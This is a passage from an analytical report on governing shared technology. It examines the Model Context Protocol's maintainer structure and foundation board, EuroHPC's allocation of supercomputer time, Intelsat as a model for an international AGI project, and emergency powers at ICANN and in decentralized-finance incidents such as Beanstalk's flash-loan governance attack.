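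The 37-day proposal affected working software by marking three of the protocol's features for removal, including Roots, an early feature that lets an application tell a server which folders to work in. The maintainers did this under a new policy on retiring features, but the proposal for that policy is dated 17 April, three days after the proposal to retire these features. According to Model Context Protocol, the core maintainers had agreed on the policy's direction at a meeting on 1 April, before anyone had submitted the text. Developers got the policy's twelve months' notice, but they had only about five weeks to argue for keeping the features.

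The oldest date in the table probably overstates how long the stateless design was under review. MCP numbers proposals in the order people submit them to the specification's files, and the stateless proposal's number comes shortly after that of the March 2026 proposal on sessions. The June 2025 date therefore probably belongs to an earlier version. All four proposals succeeded, so they don't show how long a developer waits when a proposal is refused or never finds a sponsor.

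Even the slowest proposal took less than a year, while a typical IETF document takes three. The difference will shrink somewhat. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project announced a release every six months, with the next on 30 March 2027. A proposal that isn't finished by mid-January has to wait for the September release, and the core maintainers will hold no ordinary votes on proposals for the roughly ten weeks between that deadline and the March release. The fixed schedule makes MCP slower but easier to plan around, much as three meetings a year do for the IETF.

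### Changing the project's own rules

Only a lead maintainer may propose an amendment to the governance document. The proposal must be in writing and include reasons and the exact new wording, and people get at least five days to comment. Two-thirds of all core maintainers must then approve it in a recorded vote. If the leads count as core maintainers here, as they do elsewhere in the rules, that means six votes out of eight. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company to which MCP legally belongs, must also approve the change.

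Anthropic's four employees would therefore need two more votes to amend the rules, and any three core maintainers could stop them. This is a real check, but a lead can weaken it by removing a core maintainer, which requires no one else's agreement. Nothing suggests that a lead has ever done this to win a vote. Trying it would risk alienating the core maintainers' employers, which include the companies whose support made MCP the standard.

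Soria Parra argued that letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the rules unstable, and that a 30-day comment period seemed excessive for a project whose core maintainers meet so often. The five-day period was supposed to allow for at least one meeting, but the meetings are two weeks apart, so it can easily start and finish between them. The written minimum notice for changing who holds power is also shorter than the minimum for adding a field to a message.

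The ladder and the proposal process are even easier to change, because they lie outside the governance document and the core maintainers can revise them by an ordinary majority. They did so in 2026, when they began requiring a sponsoring group and introduced the review window. Both changes may well be improvements, but the people who decide on proposals also decide how proposals reach them. A mandate from a separate slow tier is meant to prevent this. The working groups hold open meetings and do much of the deliberating, but they can't block such changes, and each group needs the core maintainers to approve its charter.

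### The foundation's board and committee

Under the terms of the donation, the AAIF's Governing Board decides on budgets, investments, recruitment and new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over technical direction and daily operations, as the Model Context Protocol project told its users at the time. The board can't order the maintainers to close a security hole or to consult server developers first. This protects the protocol from companies that might otherwise buy influence over its design, but it also means that the foundation provides no outside review of what the maintainers do and so does not supply the missing slow tier.

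Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are platinum members, and each appoints one director. Platinum members pay $350,000 a year if they already belong to the Linux Foundation. The charter caps the tier at eight members, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists it as unavailable. Gold members pay $200,000 and together elect one director. Silver members that already belong to the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their size. Silver members have no director. Associate membership is free for approved universities, non-profits and government bodies, and carries no vote.

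A Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. Only platinum members appoint people to it, and each appoints one. Anyone may watch its meetings, which the foundation records. According to Bucknall and colleagues, one of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board.

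The charter also creates a three-year startup period, during which a platinum member that has contributed a project can veto amendments to the charter, new policies, an increase in the cap on platinum members, and the admission of further projects. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. Without it, a company might hesitate to give away a valuable project, because newcomers could rewrite the terms a month later. Even with these vetoes in place, three other projects, including A2A, joined between June and September 2026.

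But three years is a long time for this technology, since MCP was only a little over a year old when the foundation opened. If the period began with the opening, the vetoes will last until December 2028, and by then many organizations may depend on MCP too heavily to reconsider how it is run.

### Board seats in three Linux Foundation funds

None of this follows automatically from being part of the Linux Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues compare the AAIF with two other Linux Foundation funds, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees the widely used server software Kubernetes, and the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a toolkit for building AI models. The last two rows of the table apply the formulas of these two funds to the AAIF's membership, counting only the 29 gold and 139 silver members that joined in three recruitment rounds during 2026.

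| Board seats | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each platinum member | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gold members | 1 for all of them | 1 per 5, at most 3 | 1 per 3 |
| Silver members | None | 1 per 10, at most 3 | 1 per 10, at most 3 |
| Others | None | Chairs of the technical and end-user bodies, 2 elected developers | 1 for associates, 1 for the technical council |
| Total with the AAIF's members | 9 | 18 | 22 |
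| Platinum share | 89% | 44% | 36% |

Under either of the other formulas, the eight largest members would lack a majority on the board. The comparison is rough because neither of the other funds caps platinum membership. Without a cap, more companies would probably have bought platinum seats at the AAIF, which would have increased the platinum share but spread it over more companies.

The CNCF also has a separate body for "end users", companies that run the software without selling it. Many AAIF members would seem to qualify. JPMorgan Chase and American Express joined as gold members in February 2026, and Royal Bank of Canada joined later in the year. These companies have the same interest in stable rules as a small developer does, and far more money, but they share one director with software vendors such as MongoDB and Vercel.

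The foundation had 146 members in February 2026, by Nalley's count, and 190 after a spring recruitment round, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. By 22 October it had 305 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). There are still only eight platinum seats, and all the gold members still share one. Members without a director now include the US government's standards agency, NIST, and Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public.

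The Agentic AI Foundation says members don't need a board seat to have influence, since they can join working groups, propose new ones, serve on committees and in some cases chair them. Seven working groups, open to every membership tier, started in February on subjects such as security, identity and commerce. This helps members, particularly a small company that wants its problem on the agenda. But the groups can only send proposals to the board and the Technical Committee, and Nalley, who chairs the board, says the groups' chairs come from the platinum and gold tiers.

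### The charge of concentrated power

In October 2026 Bucknall and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive analysis of this structure. They argue that many design choices, each fairly unremarkable, together give control to a few technology companies and their employees. All the lead and core maintainers work for the eight platinum members. Those companies also appoint the whole Technical Committee and all but one of the board's directors.

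Their more serious complaint is that the wider community can't remove any of these people. MCP has no equivalent to the checks that other organizations use. IETF leaders serve fixed terms and can be recalled. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with final authority, but a supermajority of core maintainers can remove that person. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its steering committee for two-year terms.

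The rules provide some grounds for removal. Any role may end over a breach of the code of conduct or a long absence, "following appropriate review", and the core maintainers can declare that a lead is unable to continue. But the ladder doesn't specify who would review a lead maintainer. More importantly, none of these grounds covers a lead who is active and follows the code of conduct but is persistently wrong about the protocol.

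Bucknall and colleagues are concerned about what the position would permit, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing it. A lead could favor a design that suited Anthropic's models, block a feature that helped a competitor, or reject a security measure because their employer found it inconvenient. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a decision from an honest technical judgment. In the OX Security dispute, Anthropic had a good argument for leaving the protocol alone, but also an interest in the outcome. A removable lead might have made the same choice, but developers who disagreed would have had somewhere to take their complaint.

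### Whether the project's reasons answer it

MCP's maintainers hold their roles as individuals, so no company owns a seat and engineers who change jobs keep their positions. Soria Parra's 2025 proposal justified this rule as protection against capture by any single organization, and the ladder requires maintainers to put the project ahead of their employer. The rule prevents some abuses; for example, OpenAI can't replace Nick Cooper, its employee among the core maintainers, with someone more compliant.

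Individual membership does not limit how many seats one company's employees can hold. Nobody has to rebalance the seats when a company hires several of the holders or when a lead appoints a colleague. Anthropic now employs half the voters and both people with a veto. A limit per employer would address this directly and is compatible with individual membership. MCP would not meet the limit that the Agent Name Service plans for its own committee.

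The argument from coherence is stronger. The Model Context Protocol's core group is deliberately small so that the design stays consistent as the protocol grows, and it delegates the extra work. Some evidence suggests that a small group can get rivals to cooperate. In November 2025, contributors proposed MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. Engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together from competing designs, and it launched 66 days after the proposal with support in both companies' chatbots. Hundreds of participants in an open process would have found that hard to match.

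Coherence requires a small number of people with a shared plan, but PyTorch's arrangement suggests that they don't have to be impossible to remove. The rapid growth that is supposed to justify the structure will also end at some point, but the maintainers' powers have no end date, unlike the foundation's startup period. This defense would have been much more convincing if a rule made the present arrangement lapse in, say, 2028 unless the core maintainers renewed it.

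The project's third reason is that anybody can contribute ideas. When the Model Context Protocol introduced proposals in July 2025, a developer could start one by posting an issue on GitHub. Now somebody who isn't yet a member has to ask a working group's leader or a sponsor to submit the text, and the group has to back it before the core maintainers will look at it. Some filtering is unavoidable when eight people review everything, and there are safeguards, since working group meetings are open and each core maintainer vote is recorded with a rationale. But even a completely open proposal process wouldn't answer the criticism, which is about who decides and whether anybody can replace them.

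Finally, MCP's license lets anyone who dislikes the leadership copy the specification and develop it separately. Open-source projects have long relied on the threat of such a fork to hold their leaders accountable. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that it would work for MCP. A rival protocol would start without MCP's tens of thousands of servers, and most of the companies that could afford to promote it already pay to support MCP through the AAIF. The rules also affect people whose data passes through MCP servers, most of whom couldn't fork a protocol.

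This assessment seems right about a full fork, but developers can resist more quietly by leaving a feature out of their software. MCP has for some time let servers label content with its intended audience and priority. Most developers haven't used the labels, and the November roadmap raises the possibility of dropping them. Maintainers therefore have to care what developers think if they want new features adopted. This restrains them much less when they remove something or decline to add a protection that works only if everyone uses it.

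Coherence is the only one of the four reasons that justifies much of the present structure, and it justifies the small size of the group better than the life tenure of its leaders. A removal rule like PyTorch's would not slow the project much, since the core maintainers would seldom use it. They can't propose one themselves, so Soria Parra or Delimarsky would have to.

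## Governing jointly owned AI computers

The owners of a shared supercomputer have to ration its hours, which MCP's maintainers have never had to do with the protocol. EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, makes these decisions at several speeds. Its Governing Board decides what computing time is for and how it is shared, and those decisions can stand for years. Panels of experts spend weeks or months judging large requests, while staff approve small ones in days. At each site, scheduling software selects the next job from minute to minute.

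### Dividing the hours among the owners

The board consists of the European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). AI Factories are supercomputer sites whose staff help companies and researchers use AI. The policy sets aside up to 30% of EuroHPC's computing time for AI innovation by companies and up to 25% for AI in science.

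These percentages apply to EuroHPC's share of a machine's hours, and the countries that paid for the rest of the machine control the remaining hours. Figures in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) show that the EU paid half of the €567.8 million budget for the exascale program, which covers the largest machines. If EuroHPC's share of the hours matches the EU's share of the budget, companies developing AI can get at most 15% of such a machine's hours through EuroHPC.

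Computing time is free to anyone who gets it through EuroHPC's calls, so when too many people want the same processors, EuroHPC has to refuse some of them or make them wait. A commercial cloud provider can raise its price instead.

### What each size of request requires

EuroHPC sorts requests mainly by size. The ceilings and times below come mostly from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center. A GPU hour is one hour on one AI processor, and a node is a unit that usually holds several processors. For larger requests, the promised time starts only at the next cut-off date, so the last column adds the time an applicant may have to wait until then.

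| Access mode | Ceiling | Who decides, and on what | Promised time to decision | Longest wait if EuroHPC keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU hours | Staff, on eligibility and technical feasibility | 2 working days | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU hours | Staff, on the same grounds | 4 working days | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 2.4 million GPU hours | Industrial Innovation Group, also on innovation and impact | 2 weeks after a cut-off | 4 to 5 weeks |
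| AI for Science | 90,000 node hours | AI and technical experts, also on scientific quality | 1 month after a cut-off | About 3 months |
| Regular | 1.8 million node hours | Reviewers and a committee, then the Governing Board | 4 months after a cut-off | About 10 months |
| Extreme Scale | 3 million node hours | Reviewers and a committee, then the Governing Board | 6 months after a cut-off | About 12 months |

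The first three modes are for companies. A Playground grant would run eight processors for 26 days, enough for a startup to adapt a small model. The maximum Fast Lane grant would run 64 processors for about a month, and the maximum Large Scale grant would run a thousand for 100 days.

Staff can handle the two small modes quickly because they don't compare applicants. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a short application and grants made in order of arrival, without competitive selection. If staff approve a poor project, it wastes at most 5,000 hours and ends within three months. The Large Scale panel has to judge whether one company's model is more promising than another's, and a bad choice can waste as many hours as 480 Playground grants provide.

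Sorting by size is easy to check, but it gives applicants a reason to change what they ask for. A company that needs 60,000 hours may ask for 50,000 to avoid the panel, or split its project between two applications. Sorting by size also takes no account of what the model is for. A 40,000-hour project to screen job applicants gets a faster, less thorough review than a 60,000-hour project to improve weather forecasts, although the screening project could do more harm.

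If a startup has won a challenge award from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for risky new technology, EuroHPC accepts its application without further evaluation and gives it priority. The AI for Science mode does the same for research projects that already have EU funding. Reusing an earlier judgment saves time, much as ICANN avoids disputes by using ISO's list of countries. But the earlier panel judged whether a project deserved funding, and a project can deserve funding without needing a supercomputer.

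Experts score each proposal submitted to AI for Science, but awards follow the order of arrival, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*. The experts therefore mostly decide which proposals are good enough, and an excellent proposal can lose to an adequate one submitted a week earlier. This is faster than ranking every proposal, and reviewers do not have to defend small differences in score.

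### Demand and actual waits

EuroHPC awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects between December 2021 and autumn 2025, by Wood's count, an average of about 62,000 per project. These figures cover only awards, so they don't show what share of applications succeeded or how much time the refused applicants wanted.

Computing time is scarce. For the Regular mode, IT4Innovations lists 527,040 node hours on the main part of JUPITER, Europe's largest machine. Each project can request between 25,000 and 220,000 node hours. Two projects at the maximum would use 83% of the total, and even if every project asked for the minimum, there would be room for only 21.

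The board's published decisions allow a rough check of EuroHPC's promised waiting times for the two slowest access modes. IT4Innovations expected cut-offs in March 2026 for Regular access and in April for Extreme Scale. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists board approval of a Regular round on 27 July and an Extreme Scale round on 17 November. If those were the spring rounds, Regular applicants waited four to five months instead of the promised four, and Extreme Scale applicants waited about seven months instead of six. These delays are modest for this kind of review, but AI models change a good deal in seven months. No comparable dates exist for Playground or Fast Lane, where a week's delay would matter more.

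The Extreme Scale delay may partly reflect how many decisions the board keeps for itself. By mid-November its numbered decisions for 2026 had reached 65, more than one a week. It had amended the year's work program nine times and approved the choice of supplier for the peer review website. Approving such details leaves a board of governments less time for questions only it can settle, such as whether 30% is the right share for industry.

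### The queue, and who can appeal

A project that has been granted hours must still join a queue to use them. On LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, as on many large machines, a program called Slurm orders the jobs using factors such as how long a job has waited, how big it is, and how much its owners have already used. Slurm's original formula for past use gives each project a score of 2^(−U/S), where S is the share of the machine it is entitled to and U is the share it has recently used. A project entitled to 10% scores 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 if it has used 10%, and 0.25 if it has used 20%.

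This is about as close as a shared resource comes to carrying out policy automatically, but the operators still choose settings such as how quickly the software discounts past use. If past use counts for half as much after each week, only a quarter of a huge job counts against a team two weeks later, which favors teams that work in bursts. Steady users would do better with a half-life of three months. A board that sets the shares but leaves the half-life to the operators therefore lets them decide part of how computing time is divided.

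A refused Playground applicant can fix the problem and apply again the next day, and a refused Large Scale applicant can try again at the next cut-off, two or three weeks later. Reapplying is a poor remedy in the Extreme Scale mode, where it can take another half a year or more. Because EuroHPC is an EU body, applicants can also complain to the European Ombudsman or, if a decision directly concerns them, go to the EU's General Court. But a court case commonly lasts more than a year, and no allocation in the table lasts longer than a year.

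### Credits and donated machines in the United States

American researchers get time on many university supercomputers through ACCESS, a program of the National Science Foundation. When it opened in September 2022, it had four levels of allocation, measured in credits that researchers exchange for time on particular machines. Explore offered up to 400,000 credits and required only a short description and a staff check. Discover offered up to 1.5 million and required a one-page proposal. Accelerate offered up to 3 million and required a three-page proposal and a panel review. Maximize had no credit limit, but researchers had to write up to ten pages and could apply only twice a year.

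Larger requests take more effort and time, as they do in Europe, but ACCESS decides how much computing a project gets separately from which machine it uses. If a machine is full, a researcher can exchange credits for time on another, provided that machine's operator agrees. In Europe, a Playground or Fast Lane applicant must name a single system, so a company that chooses a crowded one cannot switch. However, credits need an exchange rate, and whoever sets the number of credits required for a GPU hour affects how much computing AI projects can get compared with other projects.

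The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and has no jointly owned machine. Federal agencies and companies contribute time on their own systems, reviewers judge researchers' proposals, and staff match the successful ones to the available systems. This let the pilot start without waiting years for a new computer, but it also means that a contributor that dislikes a policy can offer less time in the future. Countries that have paid for part of a EuroHPC machine have less freedom to do this because they can't withdraw their share.

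### Private operators and public owners

The EU is now extending its model to much larger machines with private co-owners. An AI gigafactory is supposed to have more than 100,000 advanced processors (EuroHPC JU, 2026). *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. One or more countries must at least match the EU's contribution. A consortium, which may include companies that supply the technology, pays the rest and all the running costs.

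Each owner gets access time in proportion to its contribution to the capital cost. At full use, 100,000 processors provide 876 million processor-hours a year, so the EU's 17% would be about 149 million hours, enough for 62 grants at the Large Scale ceiling. Counting only capital favors the public owners, who get their hours without paying for electricity. But if the countries provide only the minimum match, the consortium keeps about two-thirds of the time.

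The Governing Board selects the consortium and sets the conditions for using the EU's hours. The EU has half the votes on these decisions. A majority must include the EU and at least 55% of participating EU countries, representing at least 65% of the combined population of all participating EU countries. The board must also monitor how the EU's hours are divided among types of user and correct any serious mismatch with demand.

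Each gigafactory will have a public body made up of the Commission and the countries that fund it. When the board makes decisions about that body, each country's votes are proportional to its funding, and approval requires 75% of all votes, with absent members' votes counted in the total. If the Union keeps its usual half of the votes, both the Union and any country that supplied more than half of the national funding can veto a decision.

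The public body must approve three kinds of decision in advance: access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns, major changes in ownership or finances, and significant changes in the gigafactory's strategic purpose. Otherwise, the consortium manages the machine itself, within its contract. Unlike IANA's mandate, which lists what the operator may do, this one mostly lists decisions that need outside approval. That suits a business that has to make thousands of unforeseen decisions, but it also lets the consortium act without approval on anything the drafters failed to predict.

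A consortium could, for example, give its own customers the best hours and leave public users the rest. The drafters clearly anticipated this, since the contract must specify the quality of service and some capacity for EU-funded research must have scheduling priority. But the operator's audit of how the EU's time was used is due only by 31 January of the following year, so a startup pushed down the queue in February could wait almost twelve months for the figures that would show this.

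### How Intelsat divided control

Governments have jointly owned commercial infrastructure before. Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964, built the first global system of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe it in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from Forethought, an Oxford research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI.

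The founders began with interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid for the service, and their votes depended on their expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States could also count domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometers, such as those to Hawaii, which raised its share. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, both managed the satellites and cast the American votes.

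Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5%. The 1964 agreement set the opening share at 61%, which fits the rules better. Later members could together hold at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so 61% could fall no lower than about 50.6%. The same reduction from 60.1% would have left the American share just below half.

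A simple majority would therefore have let the United States decide everything. To prevent this, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. If 60 days passed without agreement on a budget, contract or launch, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%. Those three countries could then pass the decision with the United States, and Europe could only delay it. The deadline broke deadlocks without letting the United States act alone, but it also gave the Americans a reason to wait out the 60 days.

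Getting interim terms quickly required a promise to renegotiate them. Talks began in February 1969, and the definitive agreements, which established four organs, took effect four years later.

| Organ | Members and votes | Ordinary meetings | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Member states, one vote each | Every two years | General policy, long-term aims, treaty amendments |
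| Meeting of Signatories | The investing telecommunications bodies, one vote each | Every year | General rules on ground stations, allotment of capacity and charges |
| Board of Governors | Larger investors and groups of smaller ones, with votes weighted by use | At least four times a year | Design, purchase and operation of satellites |
| Executive | A chief executive and staff, with COMSAT as manager until 1979 | Continuous work | Daily management |

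The treaty gave each signatory one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought's summary describes the votes as weighted by use. A small country's telephone company therefore had the same vote as COMSAT in the body that wrote the rules for sharing capacity, while the people who bought satellites answered mainly to those who paid for them. EuroHPC has no exact equivalent of this middle tier, since its Governing Board both writes the access rules and approves the largest grants.

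The definitive agreements also capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of the country's share of use. When the Board of Governors could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting weight. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block a decision under the first rule, but nearly all the other governors together could still overrule it under the second. Its share of use and votes fell to about a quarter by around 1980 as other countries' traffic grew.

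Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, so joint ownership evidently did not prevent it from moving quickly. At the time, it was operating under interim terms, with one company managing everything and one country holding most of the votes. The more balanced structure that followed inherited a working system, so its record is weaker evidence about how to build something new.

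### An Intelsat or a CERN for AI

MacAskill has since developed the precedent into a plan for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically valuable mental work as well as the best humans. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft treaty text. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. Members would ban training the most advanced models outside the project and share control over its computers and models. MacAskill mainly wants to give the project a monopoly on AGI development and make dictatorship harder in whichever country leads.

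The US would "call the shots day to day", in Forethought's words, and other countries would have real influence over only a small number of decisions. Forethought considers this arrangement more feasible and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a "CERN for AI" in 2017, and the president of the European Commission compared the gigafactories to one in 2025. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote in its council, although the states pay in proportion to national income and Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. The council appoints a director-general to run the laboratory, and committees of scientists advise on which experiments should get accelerator time. Under the same arrangement, an AI laboratory's director would make the operational decisions and no country would have a controlling vote.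 The gigafactories are more like Intelsat, since their owners get computing hours, and in some matters votes, according to what they pay.

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer Intelsat as a precedent partly because AGI, like satellites, would mostly have commercial uses, while CERN does basic science. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results and forbids military work. Neither rule would be easy to keep in a laboratory whose models could help design weapons.

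One objection to the Intelsat plan is that weighted voting favors the largest funder. The main defense is that the alternative would have been worse for the other members. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realized they lacked the technology. Through Intelsat, they got access to the inventions and some say over important decisions. US allies would have more bargaining power over AI, because the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that this could also slow the negotiations.

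Their history is also reassuring because members made most decisions unanimously. That may mean the United States took its partners' views seriously, but members who know they will lose a vote also have little reason to insist on one, so we can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right.

The fall in the American share is a better reply for satellites than for AI. Intelsat recalculated shares as use changed, and other countries were bound to make more calls as they grew richer. MacAskill's 52% is tied to ownership, so growth in other members' use would not reduce it. MacAskill and Hadshar also point out that the United States agreed to take a smaller role later because it expected its lead to shrink. If it expects its lead in AI to grow, it has much less reason to agree to the same.

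Joint ownership also raises a security problem. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving a few founding members full technical access and a larger group less. This would reduce the number of places from which a model could leak, but it would also leave most countries with no say in the project's rules, even though they would bear many of the risks.

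The division between important and daily decisions is harder to transfer to AI. A satellite manager's daily work was to keep signals moving, and the other owners could see whether it did. In an AI laboratory, routine choices include when to start a training run, which safety tests a model must pass and how much research to hand over to AI systems. If the treaty left those choices to American managers, the other members could share decisions about the budget and membership but have no vote on the ones that matter most to them. The treaty could require allied votes on some of these choices, such as any training run above a set amount of computing. It would then need a rule like Intelsat's 60-day rule, because thousands of expensive processors would sit idle while the members debated.

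## Emergency powers: acting first and ratifying later

Intelsat's 60-day rule made a stalled decision easier to pass, but 60 days is far too long if someone is stealing from users. Many organizations therefore write an emergency power into their rules that lets a small group act at once, without the usual consultation, and get approval later. The group can do things that normally need the slow tier's consent, so a badly written emergency clause can undo every other limit in a mandate.

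### The parts of an emergency power

Suppose the moderators of an agent registry learn at midnight that a popular agent is copying its users' passwords. Their emergency clause must define a trigger, the facts that justify using the power, such as evidence that an agent is stealing data. It must also say who may invoke the power and how many votes they need, for instance two of the five moderators. The scope defines what they may do; for example, they could hide the agent's entry but not give its name to someone else. The measure ends on an expiry date unless someone renews it. In ratification, the slow tier later decides whether to approve, change or reverse what the moderators did.

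A high threshold makes abuse harder, but it can also make the power unusable at night, when few moderators are available. If each of five moderators independently has an even chance of answering within an hour, at least two will answer 81% of the time, and at least four only 19% of the time. A registry that chooses the lower threshold can compensate with a narrow scope and a short expiry, which limit the harm two mistaken or dishonest moderators can do before other people review the case.

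### ICANN's temporary rules on registration data

Until 2018, ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish the name and contact details of almost everyone who registered a generic domain name. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this could become illegal from 25 May 2018. On 17 May, ICANN's board adopted a Temporary Specification, under which registrars kept collecting the details but hid most personal data from the public.

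The board was using an emergency power in its contracts with registries and registrars, which let it make temporary rules by a two-thirds vote. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2018) records the board's finding that immediate action was necessary to keep the domain name system stable or secure, and that the rules were as narrow as feasible. The board must reaffirm such rules every 90 days and can keep them in force for no more than a year, according to the contract text quoted in ICANN's *Reaffirming the Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* (2018).

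The need was real but not sudden, since the EU had adopted the GDPR in April 2016. The trigger for emergency powers is that immediate action is necessary, regardless of the reason, and by May 2018 it was. An organization can therefore qualify for these powers by putting off a hard decision until no time is left for the ordinary process.

ICANN had to start work on a permanent policy immediately after adopting the temporary one. The GNSO Council, which manages policy for generic domains, issued its *Expedited Policy Development Process Initiation Request* (2018) two months later.

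| Date | Step | What registrars had to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | Temporary Specification takes effect | Temporary Specification |
| 19 July 2018 | Council requests a permanent policy | Temporary Specification |
| August 2018 to January 2019 | Board renews the rules three times | Temporary Specification |
| May 2019 | Board adopts the community's recommendations | Interim policy, from 20 May, continuing the temporary measures |
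| August 2022 | ICANN publishes a draft for comment | Interim policy |
| 21 February 2024 | ICANN publishes the final policy | Interim policy |
| 21 August 2024 | Transition year begins | Temporary measures or the new policy |
| 21 August 2025 | Permanent policy takes full effect | Permanent policy |

The one-year limit put pressure on the slow tier. Volunteers who might otherwise have argued for years produced recommendations in about seven months, and the board adopted most of them days before its power ran out. But the limit applied only to the board's emergency power. The interim policy that continued the same measures had no deadline, and it lasted more than six years. During that time, ICANN added further recommendations to the project in 2021 and 2022 (ICANN, 2024).

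The interim policy came out of an open process in which the people affected had a say, and registrars needed time to rewrite their systems, so it would be unfair to call this an emergency that never ended. ICANN presents the outcome as a success for its policymaking process, which seems right about consultation but generous about speed. The delay also helped some participants more than others. A registrar content with the temporary measures lost nothing by waiting, while a fraud investigator who wanted better access to the hidden data had to work under those measures for seven years.

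The deadline for answering urgent requests to see hidden data took even longer. The first round of recommendations had called for one, but ICANN added it to the policy only on 12 May 2026, according to its *Registration Data Policy* (2026). A sunset clause on the interim policy might have helped, though its drafters would have had to decide what would happen if the policy expired before a replacement was ready. Reverting to full publication would have broken European law.

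### Compound and Beanstalk

Two failures in decentralized finance show what happens when an emergency power is too narrow or too broad. In this field, software on a blockchain holds users' money and makes payments automatically. People who hold a project's tokens vote on changes to the software, which then carries out the result without approval from a company or bank.

Compound is a lending service that rewards its users with a token called COMP. On 29 September 2021 it implemented an approved change to how it distributed these rewards, but a mistake in the new code let some users claim far too many tokens. They soon claimed as many as 168,000, worth about $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that built Compound, said the loss could reach at most 280,000 tokens, because that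 was all the faulty contract held.

Every repair had to go through about seven days of governance: two for review, three for voting and two more before the change took effect. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code and to reduce the company's control. In an emergency, a group of guardians could pause several of Compound's lending functions, but the drafters had not extended that power to reward distribution, so the guardians could not stop the payments.

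While voters considered a repair, someone triggered a routine transfer from Compound's reserve that sent roughly 200,000 more tokens to the faulty contract. Leshner's worst case had assumed that the reserve would not move. Voters approved a fix on 7 October, and it took effect two days later, ten days after the mistake went live. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* puts the total at $162 million, though some users returned what they had received.

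Beanstalk, which issued a digital coin meant to stay at one dollar, had a much quicker emergency procedure. Its ordinary votes took about a week, but a function called emergencyCommit carried out any proposal that was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. Users got votes by depositing assets, and the software counted deposits made only seconds earlier.

On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to themselves. A day later, they took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower repays them within the same transaction. In that transaction, the attacker deposited the money to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, called emergencyCommit, received the assets and repaid the lenders. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

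A two-thirds threshold offers little protection when anyone can borrow the votes for a fee. One of the main lenders charged 0.09%, so borrowing a billion dollars would have cost about $900,000. Beanstalk could have prevented this attack by counting only votes that people held before the attacker made the proposal. The emergency function also didn't require anyone to show that an emergency existed, and voters could use it to do anything the software could do, including giving away the deposits.

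Compound's ordinary procedure would have stopped the Beanstalk attacker, because nobody can keep a flash loan open through three days of voting. Beanstalk's emergency procedure would have let Compound's voters stop the payments after a day. It would be safer than either to let a known group pause payments quickly but require the slow process for any change that moves money, because a wrongful pause inconveniences users for only a few days, while money paid out wrongly may never be recovered.

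A known group can be deceived into approving an attack. Drift, a trading service on another blockchain, had a Security Council with administrative control over its software. In 2026 attackers posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than a million dollars to win their trust. They then obtained the council's signatures in advance, which Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) compares to a blank cheque. On 1 April they used the signatures to take about $285 million in twelve minutes. The attackers did not need to borrow votes because the council's signatures were enough, and Drift had no waiting period in which someone might have noticed the attack.

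### Arbitrum's elected council

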